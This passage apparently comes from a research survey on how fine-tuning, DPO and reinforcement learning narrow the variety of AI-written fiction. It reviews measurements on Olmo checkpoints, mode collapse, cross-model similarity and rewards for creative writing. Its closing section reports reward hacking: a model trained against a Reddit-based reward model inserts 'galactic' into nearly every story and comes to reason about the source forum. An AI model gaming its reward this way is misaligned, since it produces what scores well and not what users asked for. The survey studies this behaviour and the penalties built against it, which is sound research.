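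An average distance of 0.2 is hard to picture, so many studies also report the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022). It borrows an idea from ecology and estimates the effective number of distinct items in a set. To calculate it for n stories, we put the similarities of all pairs in a square table, divide every entry by n and find the table's eigenvalues, written λ. These are never negative and add up to one, so we can treat them as probabilities and take the exponential of their entropy:

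Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The result is 1 if all the stories are identical and n if they are completely dissimilar.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) illustrates the idea with a simple rule for coloured shapes, which we can adapt to stories. Two stories have a similarity of 1 if they share both the bear's companion and the plot, 0.5 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither. Suppose a model writes three stories, in which a seal teaches the bear to swim, a seal shares a sandwich with the bear, and a crab helps the bear build a raft. The eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the score is 2.75, slightly below three because two of the stories have a seal.

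A model can have a low Vendi score without repeating a few stories word for word. For example, sixteen different stories would score about 2.7 if every pair had a similarity of 0.8. The Vendi score and the average distance usually come from the same embeddings, so agreement between them isn't independent evidence.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, all with about 7 billion parameters. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, contested questions and stories. Each checkpoint generated 16 answers to every prompt, with the same sampling settings throughout.

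The checkpoints follow three routes from the same base model. Models on the Think route write out their reasoning before they answer. Their fine-tuning data contained about 2.3 million worked answers by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Models on the Instruct route answer directly, and their training data came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both routes continue with DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Six further models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

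The changes below are percentages of the base model's average embedding distance, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The same sequence of methods therefore removed variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data. They argue that a model that imitates only two teachers loses variety at once, leaving little for DPO to remove, whereas a model with more teachers keeps some variety, which DPO then removes.

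The Instruct route starts from the Think model, which had already lost 62 per cent of its variety, rather than from the base model. Fine-tuning the Think model on the wider data raised its variety on 13 of the 15 tasks, so supervised fine-tuning can restore variety as well as remove it.

The Instruct data also leaves out the written reasoning and adds other kinds of task, so the number of teachers isn't the only difference between the two datasets. To test whether the reasoning itself narrowed the answers, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip it. On story prompts, the average distance rose only from 0.199 to 0.245, still less than half the base model's 0.540. The reasoning is therefore probably not the main cause, but this doesn't show that the number of teachers is. Testing that would require an experiment that varies only the number of teachers. Both routes finished with about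 a third of the original variety, so the wider data made little difference in the end.

The 93 per cent is weaker evidence in favour of reinforcement learning than it looks. These models were trained with rewards for tasks such as mathematics, code and following instructions, and no reward was designed for stories. They kept their variety on story prompts, but an AI judge rated their stories no better than the base model's. They also learned less elsewhere, correctly answering 50 to 61 per cent of a set of mathematical word problems, compared with 93 per cent for the finished Think model. A reward model trained on readers' choices would directly reward certain kinds of story, and these results can't show how much variety would remain.

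### Better stories, but fewer of them

The story prompts came from a collection called WritingPrompts. GPT-4.1 mini compared each model's stories with the base model's, seeing every pair in both orders:

| Checkpoint | Average distance | Effective number of stories, out of 16 | Preferred to the base model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 6.9 | – |
| Think, after fine-tuning | 0.240 | 2.9 | 96.8% |
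| Think, after DPO | 0.205 | 2.6 | 98.0% |
| Think, finished | 0.199 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning | 0.276 | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.225 | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, finished | 0.202 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only (six models) | 0.523–0.546 | 6.7–7.0 | 49–55% |

For stories, as for the average task, supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss on both routes. On the Instruct route, it caused almost four-fifths of the loss, compared with under three-fifths on average. The wider Instruct data recovered about 12 per cent of what the Think model had lost on stories, compared with a median of 40 per cent across all tasks.

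The training looks very successful by the last column but unsuccessful by the effective number of stories, and both columns need careful interpretation. A base model may answer a story prompt with more prompts or a stray web page, so a trained model can win many comparisons just by writing a story. Karouzos and colleagues treat the judge's verdicts as supplementary evidence because such judges have known limitations on creative work. They also compared every checkpoint with the base model, not with the previous checkpoint, so the rise from 93.1 to 96.9 per cent doesn't measure how often readers would prefer a story written after DPO to one written before it.

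The same stray pages can inflate the base model's variety. A set containing a story, a list of prompts and an advertisement is very diverse but of little use to someone who wants three stories. If only two of the base model's 16 answers are readable stories, it offers at most two distinct ones, fewer than the finished models' 2.6. If eight are readable and they differ from one another as much as the full set does, the effective number is about five, and the base model is ahead. We can't tell from the published figures which case is closer to the truth.

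On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could separate the two effects by discarding the wrong answers and measuring variety again. More than half of the loss on mathematics problems remained among the correct answers. On HumanEval, a coding test, about a tenth remained, so most of the variety lost there had come from wrong answers. They also cite a 2025 study by Alexander Shypula and others in which preference-trained models were more varied when only high-quality outputs were counted.

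In place of a correct answer, raters could set a minimum standard, such as requiring a complete story that answers the prompt. Researchers could then count the effective number of stories that pass. The standard would have to be low, because a strict one would exclude stories that suit a minority taste, and a narrower range of stories would then score higher on a measure meant to detect narrowing.

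The word counts changed in the opposite direction from the embeddings. A length-adjusted measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to about 0.80 for both finished models. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that trained models say much the same thing in varied language. The base model may also have repeated phrases within a story, which would lower its score even if its 16 stories were about different things. Either way, a developer who relied on word counts would have seen variety increase.

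### Continuing other people's stories

Embedding distances show that stories have become more alike, but not what they have lost. To study what was lost, Li and colleagues used four larger Olmo checkpoints, each with 32 billion parameters: the base model and the Instruct model after fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. They cut off human stories at 40, 60, 80 or 90 per cent of their length, had each model write five continuations, and compared these with the real endings.

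The stories came from three sources. The *New Yorker* published 3,023 of them between 1945 and 2019. Another 230 came from workshops in which 28 recruited writers responded to prompts, and 100 came from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish.

To study theme, Li and colleagues measured the embedding distance from each sentence to the next. A passage that describes a kitchen for five sentences and then skips ten years has several small distances and one large one. Dividing the standard deviation of these distances by their average measures how uneven they are. For emotion, a classifier assigned each sentence to a category, such as conflict (anger, annoyance, disapproval or disgust), surprise and curiosity, or neutral. For style, another encoder represented how a passage was written, with as little influence from its content as possible.

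These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories:

| Measure | Human | Base | Fine-tuned | After DPO | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| Style variation among five continuations of one opening (base = 1) | – | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

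The finished model moved through its themes in slightly larger steps on average than the human writers did (1.167 against 1.133), but its steps were more uniform. When Li and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each continuation, unevenness fell by 0.023 for the human continuations and by only 0.005 for the finished model's. Sentence order therefore accounted for much of the unevenness in the human writing but very little of it in the model's.

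Anger and surprise were rarer in the model's endings than in the human ones, but fear and sadness were slightly more common. The emotion classifier matched its reference labels on only 66 per cent of test sentences. Li and colleagues simulated the effect of these errors and found that they would shrink the gap between human and model endings rather than create it.

They also consider whether training does what a good editor does, by cutting excess emotion and imposing a consistent style. They reject this partly because the finished model ended up further from the human level than the base model had been. Their figures support that claim only for neutral sentences. For conflict, the base model was 27 points above the human level and the finished model was 12 points below it. For surprise and curiosity, the gap also shrank, from about 12 points to 8. Their stronger argument is that the *New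 Yorker* stories had been professionally edited, and the finished model's style was further from the style of those stories than the base model's was.

The base model is a questionable baseline here too. Its *New Yorker* continuations averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with about 16 in the human endings, which suggests many of them rambled. It also received only the opening of the story, while the trained models received instructions to continue it. When Li and colleagues gave the base model similar instructions, the variation in style across its *New Yorker* continuations fell from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70 times, and fine-tuning then lowered it to 0.52. The change of prompt could therefore account for more than 90% of the apparent effect of fine-tuning on style in these stories. The instructions made little difference to the other two sets of stories and didn't produce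 the uniformity of theme.

### Three kinds of fiction, one manner

The human endings differed greatly between sources. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together marked 41 per cent of sentences in the *New Yorker* endings, 26 per cent in the workshop stories and 23 per cent on StoryStar. The finished model's figures were 21, 20 and 17 per cent. It also wrote in almost indistinguishable styles for the three sources, although it was instructed to keep each story's tone, style and voice.

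The finished model wrote in much the same way for all three, so the gap was largest where the human writing was most unusual. For emotion, it was about 20 percentage points in the *New Yorker* stories and 6 or 7 in the others. For theme, however, the gap was at least as large for StoryStar as for the *New Yorker*.

A developer who tests style against only one source could reach opposite conclusions depending on the source. Li and colleagues measured the distance between the model's sentences and human ones, which is near 0 when their styles match. By this measure, training from the base model to the finished one made the model worse at imitating literary fiction, with its distance from the *New Yorker* stories rising from 0.25 to 0.52, but better at imitating amateur fiction, with its distance from the workshop stories falling from 0.09 to 0.02.

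This pattern resembles the division between experts and general readers in the author-imitation study, but Li and colleagues didn't ask anyone to read the continuations. The measurements show that the endings became more alike. Establishing whether they also became duller would require a reader study, since some readers may prefer an even pace and a calmer tone.

Results from other model families partly agree. Li and colleagues compared the base and finished versions of Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on all three sources. Theme became more even and the emotional share fell in all nine comparisons. Variation in style across stories fell in five and rose in four, so whether style narrows may depend on how the developer trains its models. These comparisons cover only the start and end of training, so they don't show which stage caused the changes.

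### How much preference learning contributes

The step from supervised fine-tuning to DPO shows the effect of preference learning most clearly, because the models before and after it receive the same kind of prompt. In Li and colleagues' study, variation in style among continuations of the same opening fell by 55 per cent at this step, from 0.83 to 0.37. The continuations were of similar length before and after, so length doesn't explain the fall. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found a smaller fall in average distance, of 15 per cent on the Think route and 18 per cent on the Instruct route.

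The two results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Fine-tuning may have the most influence on what a model writes about, while DPO narrows how it writes. This explanation needs a direct test, because the studies also used models of different sizes, and a long human opening restricts a story's content far more than a short prompt does.

Both studies found that DPO reduces variety in stories, as the theory of split votes predicts, but it clearly isn't the only cause. On story prompts, it accounted for about a tenth of the total loss of variety on the Think route and about a seventh on the Instruct route. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), which also compares stages on open-ended requests, likewise reports that outputs were already strikingly similar after supervised fine-tuning, and suggests that the convergence may start even earlier, in the base model.

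These shares could understate the influence of preference learning for two reasons. Fine-tuning comes first, when there is the most variety to remove, and DPO might have removed more if developers had applied it directly to the base model. The fine-tuning data also came largely from models such as GPT-4 that had undergone RLHF, so a model that imitates their answers can inherit a lack of variety caused by preference learning. Fine-tuning one copy of the base model on varied human stories and another on stories by GPT-4 would help to separate this inherited effect from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

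GPT models judged some of the DPO preference pairs on the Instruct route, so the loss at that step can't be attributed to human taste alone. All the stage-by-stage figures in both studies come from the Olmo family. The losses could occur at other stages for a developer with different data, since the stages differed even between the two Olmo routes.

### Narrow defaults and lost abilities

A model that always writes about the bear meeting a seal when given a neutral prompt may still write about a crab when asked. Its narrowness would then be a default that any user could override. If it can no longer write the crab story well, the training has done more lasting damage. Samples from a neutral prompt aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

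Dierking and colleagues tested whether models trained on one side of a disagreement over cultural values could still answer from the other side when instructed to. Besides asking neutral questions, they described one side, such as individual autonomy, and told the model to answer accordingly. At the start, the models could follow either side. As one-sided training continued, they increasingly gave the trained answer whichever side the instructions named. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF all had this effect, and a weaker KL penalty made it worse. The models' ability to argue for the untrained side in their own words lasted longer than their ability to select it from two options, but it also declined with further training.

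The models might have understood the instruction and refused it, or they might have lost the ability to tell which answer fitted. To find out, Dierking and colleagues asked them only to identify the answer that expressed a given view. This ability declined at a similar rate to the ability to follow instructions, and most failures to follow an instruction came with a failure to recognise the right answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 models, which had almost completely lost both abilities, on recognition questions alone. After a few updates, the models scored above 90 per cent on new questions for both abilities and largely kept their trained defaults. The recognition questions were worded much like the instructions, which may explain some of the recovery.

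Nobody has run this experiment on stories, and choosing between two everyday decisions is much simpler than changing literary style. Li and colleagues' finished model did show a similar failure with fiction. When told to match each of three kinds of fiction, it continued them all in nearly the same manner. To find out whether the same remedy works for fiction, a developer could train a model to recognise which of two passages fits a requested style, then test whether it can write in that style again.

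## Samples from released models

Most people use models whose developers publish neither checkpoints nor training data. Anyone can still send such a model the same prompt a thousand times and compare the answers. These samples show how varied the model's answers are but rarely why, because different causes can produce the same answers. If the bear in a model's stories always has a seal for a friend, that pattern may have come from web text, example answers in fine-tuning or raters' choices.

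### A wrong diagnosis in 2022

An early example is *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post by janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI company Conjecture. The post compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer, and it often gave its next word a probability above 99 per cent. The base model's replies varied much more. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, the base model spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

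Users couldn't easily undo this narrowing. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common, changed little at 1.4 and produced nonsense at 1.9. When janus rewrote the second sentence of an answer and let the model continue, it still ended with the same sentence, word for word. The same problem appeared in fiction. In joke stories about a lawyer for a Google chatbot, the narrator kept leaving just as the plot got going.

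The post's original title attributed the collapse to RLHF. Within two weeks, janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), because OpenAI had trained the model with a different method that used the same human feedback data. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), that method was supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples, and the collapse was stronger in this model than in OpenAI's RLHF models.

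The observations were sound, but the explanation was wrong. The correction still doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause, because if a developer fine-tunes only on answers that raters scored highly, the raters' taste determines what the model imitates. The comparison with davinci was also uncertain, since janus thought text-davinci-002 had probably started from a different base model.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* also recounts a second-hand anecdote about an accident at OpenAI. The cause was much clearer in this case because the people involved knew what they had rewarded. Paul Christiano told janus that a model trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment had steered every story towards a wedding party. In at least one case, it ended the story it was writing and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

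### Elias and the lighthouse

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) uses a much larger sample of 20,000 stories. Four models each received five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times per version. An AI model extracted the characters' names, settings and professions, and a statistical procedure picked out the most common words. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2 per cent, a keeper in 48.1 per cent and someone called Elias in 26.5 per cent. Claude gave 56 per cent of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

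Hamilton and Mimno report little difference between the models, but their own counts show that the favourite names differed sharply. These are the rates per million words:

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | Olmo 7B Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| Lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

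The 88.3 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that each model repeats itself than that the models resemble each other. If each of the four models used one name of its own in every story, a list of four names would cover all the stories even though no two models shared a name. The lighthouse is stronger evidence of similarity because it was common in all four models' stories.

The prompts also left everything open, so they showed what the models write by default, not the limits of what the models can write. Hamilton and Mimno say they saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts and larger models, but they give no figures for either.

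### The search for a source

Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source of these words. They first compared the generated stories with 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 and found that "Elias" was about 900 times as common in the generated stories. Amateur fiction was no closer to the generated stories, as only 235 of 272,600 human-written stories from Reddit mentioned a lighthouse.

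The training data of three of the models is secret, but the data for Olmo 3 is public. The researchers trained a classifier to pick out fiction from its web text and from its post-training data, which covers fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. These are the rates per million words:

| Word | Generated stories | Novels | Web fiction | Post-training stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
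| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The post-training data is a plausible source for some of the names. "Elara", the name Olmo used most, was 90 times as common there as in web fiction. The lighthouse is harder to explain, since it was only about twice as common there.

Only about 3,000 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words, but the share rose from 3.0 per cent of the fine-tuning stories to 8.0 per cent of the DPO stories and 10.9 per cent of the reinforcement-learning stories. This pattern suggests that preference learning may be a cause, but it doesn't show that raters or AI judges favoured such stories. For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If the rejected answers contained the words just as often, the labels would not train the model to use them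 more. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from the scores of its own answers, so the stories in the dataset may matter less than which answers the reward scores highly.

The rarity of these stories doesn't clear preference learning either. Suppose a fine-tuned model writes a lighthouse story 3 per cent of the time, and raters prefer lighthouse stories to others 60 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, the formula for a split vote gives

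odds of a lighthouse story = (0.03 / 0.97) × (0.6 / 0.4)^10 ≈ 1.78

A mild preference for lighthouses among raters would be enough to make the trained model write about one 64 per cent of the time. Nobody has measured whether raters have this preference.

Hamilton and Mimno offer a different explanation. Many of the post-training stories were fan fiction or contained adult content, and they speculate that training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and unsuitable material, which leaves the safest stories. They leave this idea to future work. It could explain why a model avoids fan fiction, but not why it chooses a lighthouse over a bakery or a railway station. Comparing how often the preferred and rejected answers contain the avoided material could help test it.

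### Similarity between companies' models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied a wider range of requests. They collected 26,070 open-ended queries that people had sent to GPT-4, 58 per cent of which asked for creative content. They then sampled 50 answers to each of 100 of these queries from each of more than 70 models. For the 25 models in their main analysis, the average cosine similarity among one model's answers to a query was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases.

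Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe a range of phone cases. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the similarity may come from developers sharing data sources or training on text from one another's models, but they don't separate the effects of pretraining from those of alignment.

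How alarming these numbers are depends on the comparison. Pairs of answers to unrelated queries had a similarity of only about 0.1, but those answers don't share a topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter comparison, pairing answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them were above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs were above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same prompt, but some repetition of ideas remains.

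The two teams also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label 2,150 answers from the original team's models. A river appeared in 90 per cent and weaving in only 3 per cent, so one idea dominated and many others were rare. In their own sample from 15 mostly newer models, a river appeared in 81 per cent of answers. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so it is a poor guide to the rest.

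Neither team compared the models with people. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and a thousand people might choose it nearly as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded the results because they suspected AI had written most of them.

In a test of different prompts, the most effective rewordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, reduced the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and nobody checked whether the metaphors were good. Some of the narrowness is therefore a default that users can change, though these rewordings didn't remove it.

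### Scores where raters are divided

*Artificial Hivemind* also includes 25 independent judgements of each of 750 single answers and 500 pairs, a kind of data that most tests of reward models lack. Jiang and colleagues compared these judgements with scores from six leading reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. For the language models, the score was the probability that the model gave to the answer.

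The scores followed the average human rating less closely when people disagreed about an answer or when competing answers were of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these systems are poorly calibrated to answers people disagree about.

The fall in correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Like agreement between readers, a correlation tends to shrink when the items being compared are alike, even if the reward model's errors are no larger. Answers that divide raters may shrink it in the same way, because their average ratings tend to fall near the middle of the scale.

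Researchers could also use the 25 votes on each pair to compare the split a reward model predicts directly with the real one. The margin of error on a single pair is about 20 percentage points, so 25 votes are usually enough to tell an 80–20 split from an even one, but too few to tell 55–45 from 50–50.

### What developers can see

Developers have records that outside researchers lack. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit to a specific reward. After the release of GPT-5.1, mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 per cent. OpenAI later found that two-thirds of the mentions were in answers to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5 per cent of all answers. Answers in this style therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers.

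The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the habit. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the personality gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76 per cent of the datasets. As the habit grew under the Nerdy instructions, it grew by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also found many answers with these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, so one model's habit could pass to the next.

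This is much stronger evidence about cause than a sample of finished answers, although OpenAI didn't report a matched training run without the reward. It also shows why standard tests can miss such effects. No benchmark score fell, and a single goblin is harmless and may even be charming. Employees and users noticed the problem only because they saw the same joke repeatedly.

OpenAI's public statements about writing quality are less informative. In March 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an unreleased model that was "really good" at creative writing and shared a story the model had written about AI and grief. Readers were divided over the story, according to The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing*. Ten months later, Altman said of GPT-5.2's writing, "I think we just screwed that up." He explained that the company had put most of its effort into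 reasoning, coding and engineering, according to Futurism's *Regression to Mean*. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* notes that OpenAI had promoted the earlier GPT-4.5 partly for its writing, but GPT-5.2 mainly for technical and professional work.

Altman's admission suggests that a model's writing can get worse while it improves at tasks with checkable answers. It doesn't show that preference learning was responsible, since he blamed limited attention and gave no measurements. The launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 adds little evidence. OpenAI published dozens of benchmark scores, none for fiction, and discussed writing mainly as the production of clear documents and reports that follow a company's templates.

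### What public votes measure

Public voting compares models without depending on the developer. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into Bradley–Terry scores. In LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues released 16,038 of these votes, covering 20 models and more than 121 languages.

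For creative prompts, such a vote has a clear advantage over ordinary preference labels because the voter wrote the request and knows what they wanted, whereas a hired labeller has to guess. But the resulting score measures only how often visitors to the site prefer one story from a model to one story from a rival, so a model that gives every visitor the same story can still rank first.

Regular visitors may learn to recognise the models. A voter who has often seen a character named Elias could guess that Gemini wrote the story, and the comparison would no longer be blind. The voter might then mark the story down for a habit that a newcomer wouldn't notice, or vote for a favourite company.

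Frick and colleagues also used voting to test reward models by their effects. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO for each reward model, then had visitors compare the copies' answers. Visitors cast 12,190 votes, about 190 for each pair of models, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Unlike a hit rate, this design measures how a reward model affects the finished text. The prompts weren't specifically creative, and voters still saw one answer from each model at a time. A version for fiction could show voters five stories from each model, written from the same prompt, and ask which set they prefer.

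## Training experiments: rewarding creativity and keeping variety

Training experiments give better evidence about causes than samples from a finished model, because researchers can change the reward, the data or the objective and compare the result with a model trained without the change. Some teams have optimized models more strongly for a reward meant to capture good writing. Others have tried to stop training from narrowing the range of stories a model writes. In both cases, if the judge of the stories resembles the reward used in training, a higher score may show only that the model learned to satisfy that judge.

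### A reward learned from screenwriters

In *Rewarding Creativity*, researchers at Alibaba trained a model to continue a story from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of the next events. They started with more than 4,000 pairs of continuations in which professional screenwriters had picked the better one. The screenwriters had given no reasons, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate them. They kept only the pairs where Gemini chose the screenwriter's pick whichever continuation was shown first, which left about 1,400.

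They fine-tuned a generative reward model on this reasoning, then continued with reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on new pairs on which several AI models agreed. The largest version matched screenwriters' choices on 68.3 per cent of the test pairs, compared with 62.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge without training for the task, and 54.1 per cent for a scalar reward model of the same size. It isn't clear whose preferences the reward model learned, because the main text describes screenwriters' labels but an appendix says the preference data came from AI models such as Gemini and Claude.

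The story writer was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already trained on a large body of fiction and on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. During reinforcement learning, it wrote several continuations for each prompt. The researchers picked one at random as a reference, and every other continuation earned 1 if the reward model preferred it to the reference and −1 if not. Human annotators then compared the finished model's stories with others on 300 new prompts:

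| Compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A model trained with the scalar reward | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

These results are fairly strong evidence of improvement because people judged the stories. They also suggest that the reinforcement learning mattered more than the novels. Ignoring ties, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that Gemini would have beaten the model about 64 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning. It also implies that the model trained with the scalar reward would have beaten the starting model only about 56 per cent of the time. This small gain is unsurprising, since the scalar reward was right only slightly more often than chance. The result doesn't count against scalar rewards in general, because the scalar model in LitBench reached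 78 per cent on its own test.

The paper doesn't say who the annotators were or whether they knew which model had written each story. It also doesn't measure variety.

### Greetings graded by an AI judge

Human labels are expensive, so developers often use AI feedback instead. Wei, Lu and colleagues compared two rewards based on AI feedback in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025). They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write Chinese greetings for festivals and everyday events such as buying a car.

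One reward came from a scalar reward model trained on 7,896 pairs selected by a panel of AI agents. One agent argued for a greeting, another argued against it, a third decided and a fourth checked the decision. The other reward came from an AI judge that scored each greeting 1 or 0. To improve the judge's instructions, one model wrote bad greetings that were hard to detect and another explained the judge's mistakes.

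Wei and colleagues tested both systems on 2,000 greetings, half popular with users and half unpopular, as measured by clicks and copying. The panel classified 87.6 per cent correctly and the judge 85.5 per cent. The judge was lenient, accepting 97.7 per cent of the popular greetings but also about 27 per cent of the unpopular ones.

They then used the panel, the judge and human evaluators to grade the trained models. These are the shares of everyday greetings that each accepted:

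| Model | AI panel | AI judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before this training | 47.6% | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 80.2% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then the reward model | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| AI judge as reward, no fine-tuning | 91.0% | 93.4% | 92.4% |

The first two columns can't confirm that the greetings improved, because the systems that produced those scores also supplied the rewards or the data behind the rewards. The human column supports a smaller improvement. The model trained on the judge's verdicts scored 8.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model according to the judge, and 6.2 points higher according to people. The model trained with the reward model gained 9.2 points according to the panel and 5.0 according to people.

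Wei and colleagues conclude that the AI judge is the better reward, but people accepted greetings from the model trained with it only 1.2 percentage points more often. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of about 500 greetings per model, which would put the margin of error on that difference at about three points. The judge had a clearer practical advantage, because it worked without prior fine-tuning, whereas training on the reward model alone failed to converge.

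The acceptance rate is also a weak measure of creativity. Evaluators scored each greeting from 1 to 3 on five qualities, with creativity counting for 30 per cent, and accepted it if the weighted average was at least 2. A greeting that scored 1 for creativity, 3 for language and 2 for everything else would average exactly 2.0 and be accepted.

### Reward hacking in fiction

A rising score can also be a sign of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to measure. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking in fiction in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Their reward was the LitBench team's scalar reward model, which had learned from Reddit votes. They used it to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model already trained as an assistant. At each of 200 steps, the model wrote 16 stories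 for each of 32 prompts, and training made stories that scored above the average for their prompt more likely.

The reward model's score rose throughout training. To check whether the stories were improving, the researchers also used EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a benchmark in which an AI judge grades 96 stories on 22 criteria. The trained model peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and finished at 54.8. Some of the fall may be chance, since the peak is the best of several checkpoints, but the average near the end of training was also lower, at 56.0.

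By the end of training, almost every story the model wrote for a set of new prompts contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. The model's written reasoning also changed, although the reward model never scored it. The share of reasoning that named the Reddit forum behind the prompts grew from 1 to 59 per cent.

This was a much harder test of the reward model than the one in LitBench, where it only had to rank 64 stories per prompt. Over 200 steps, the model in training wrote about 102,000 stories and kept adapting to the reward model's scores. A reward model can be useful for choosing among ordinary stories and still fail when another model adapts to its scores over that many stories.

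### How the penalties are found

Baldo and colleagues tried to stop the hacking with a system called Dynalize, which adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, receives 32 recent stories with their reward scores. It looks for flaws that seem to earn high rewards and describes each one so that a judge could recognise it in a single story. A proposed penalty needs evidence from at least two prompts, and another check rejects it if an existing penalty covers the same flaw. Each round adds at most one penalty.

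A smaller model then checks every new story against the whole list. The training reward becomes

r(y) − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

A story that scores 12 and triggers three penalties therefore earns 10.5. Dynalize drops a penalty when no story in a step triggers it.

These are some of the penalties from the fiction run, with the step at which each joined the list:

| Step | Pattern | Description |
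|---|---|---|
| 10 | Pseudo-profound dialogue | Characters exchange dramatic lines that contradict each other or say nothing |
| 40 | Cosmic stakes | A sheep turns out to be preventing the destruction of a continent |
| 55 | Dialogue as philosophy | A god lectures at length on the nature of destruction |
| 85 | World as metaphor | A whole society, built around something like toothpaste or bridge engineering, exists to teach one emotional lesson |
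| 95 | Instant conversion | A villain or sceptic gives in after a short speech |
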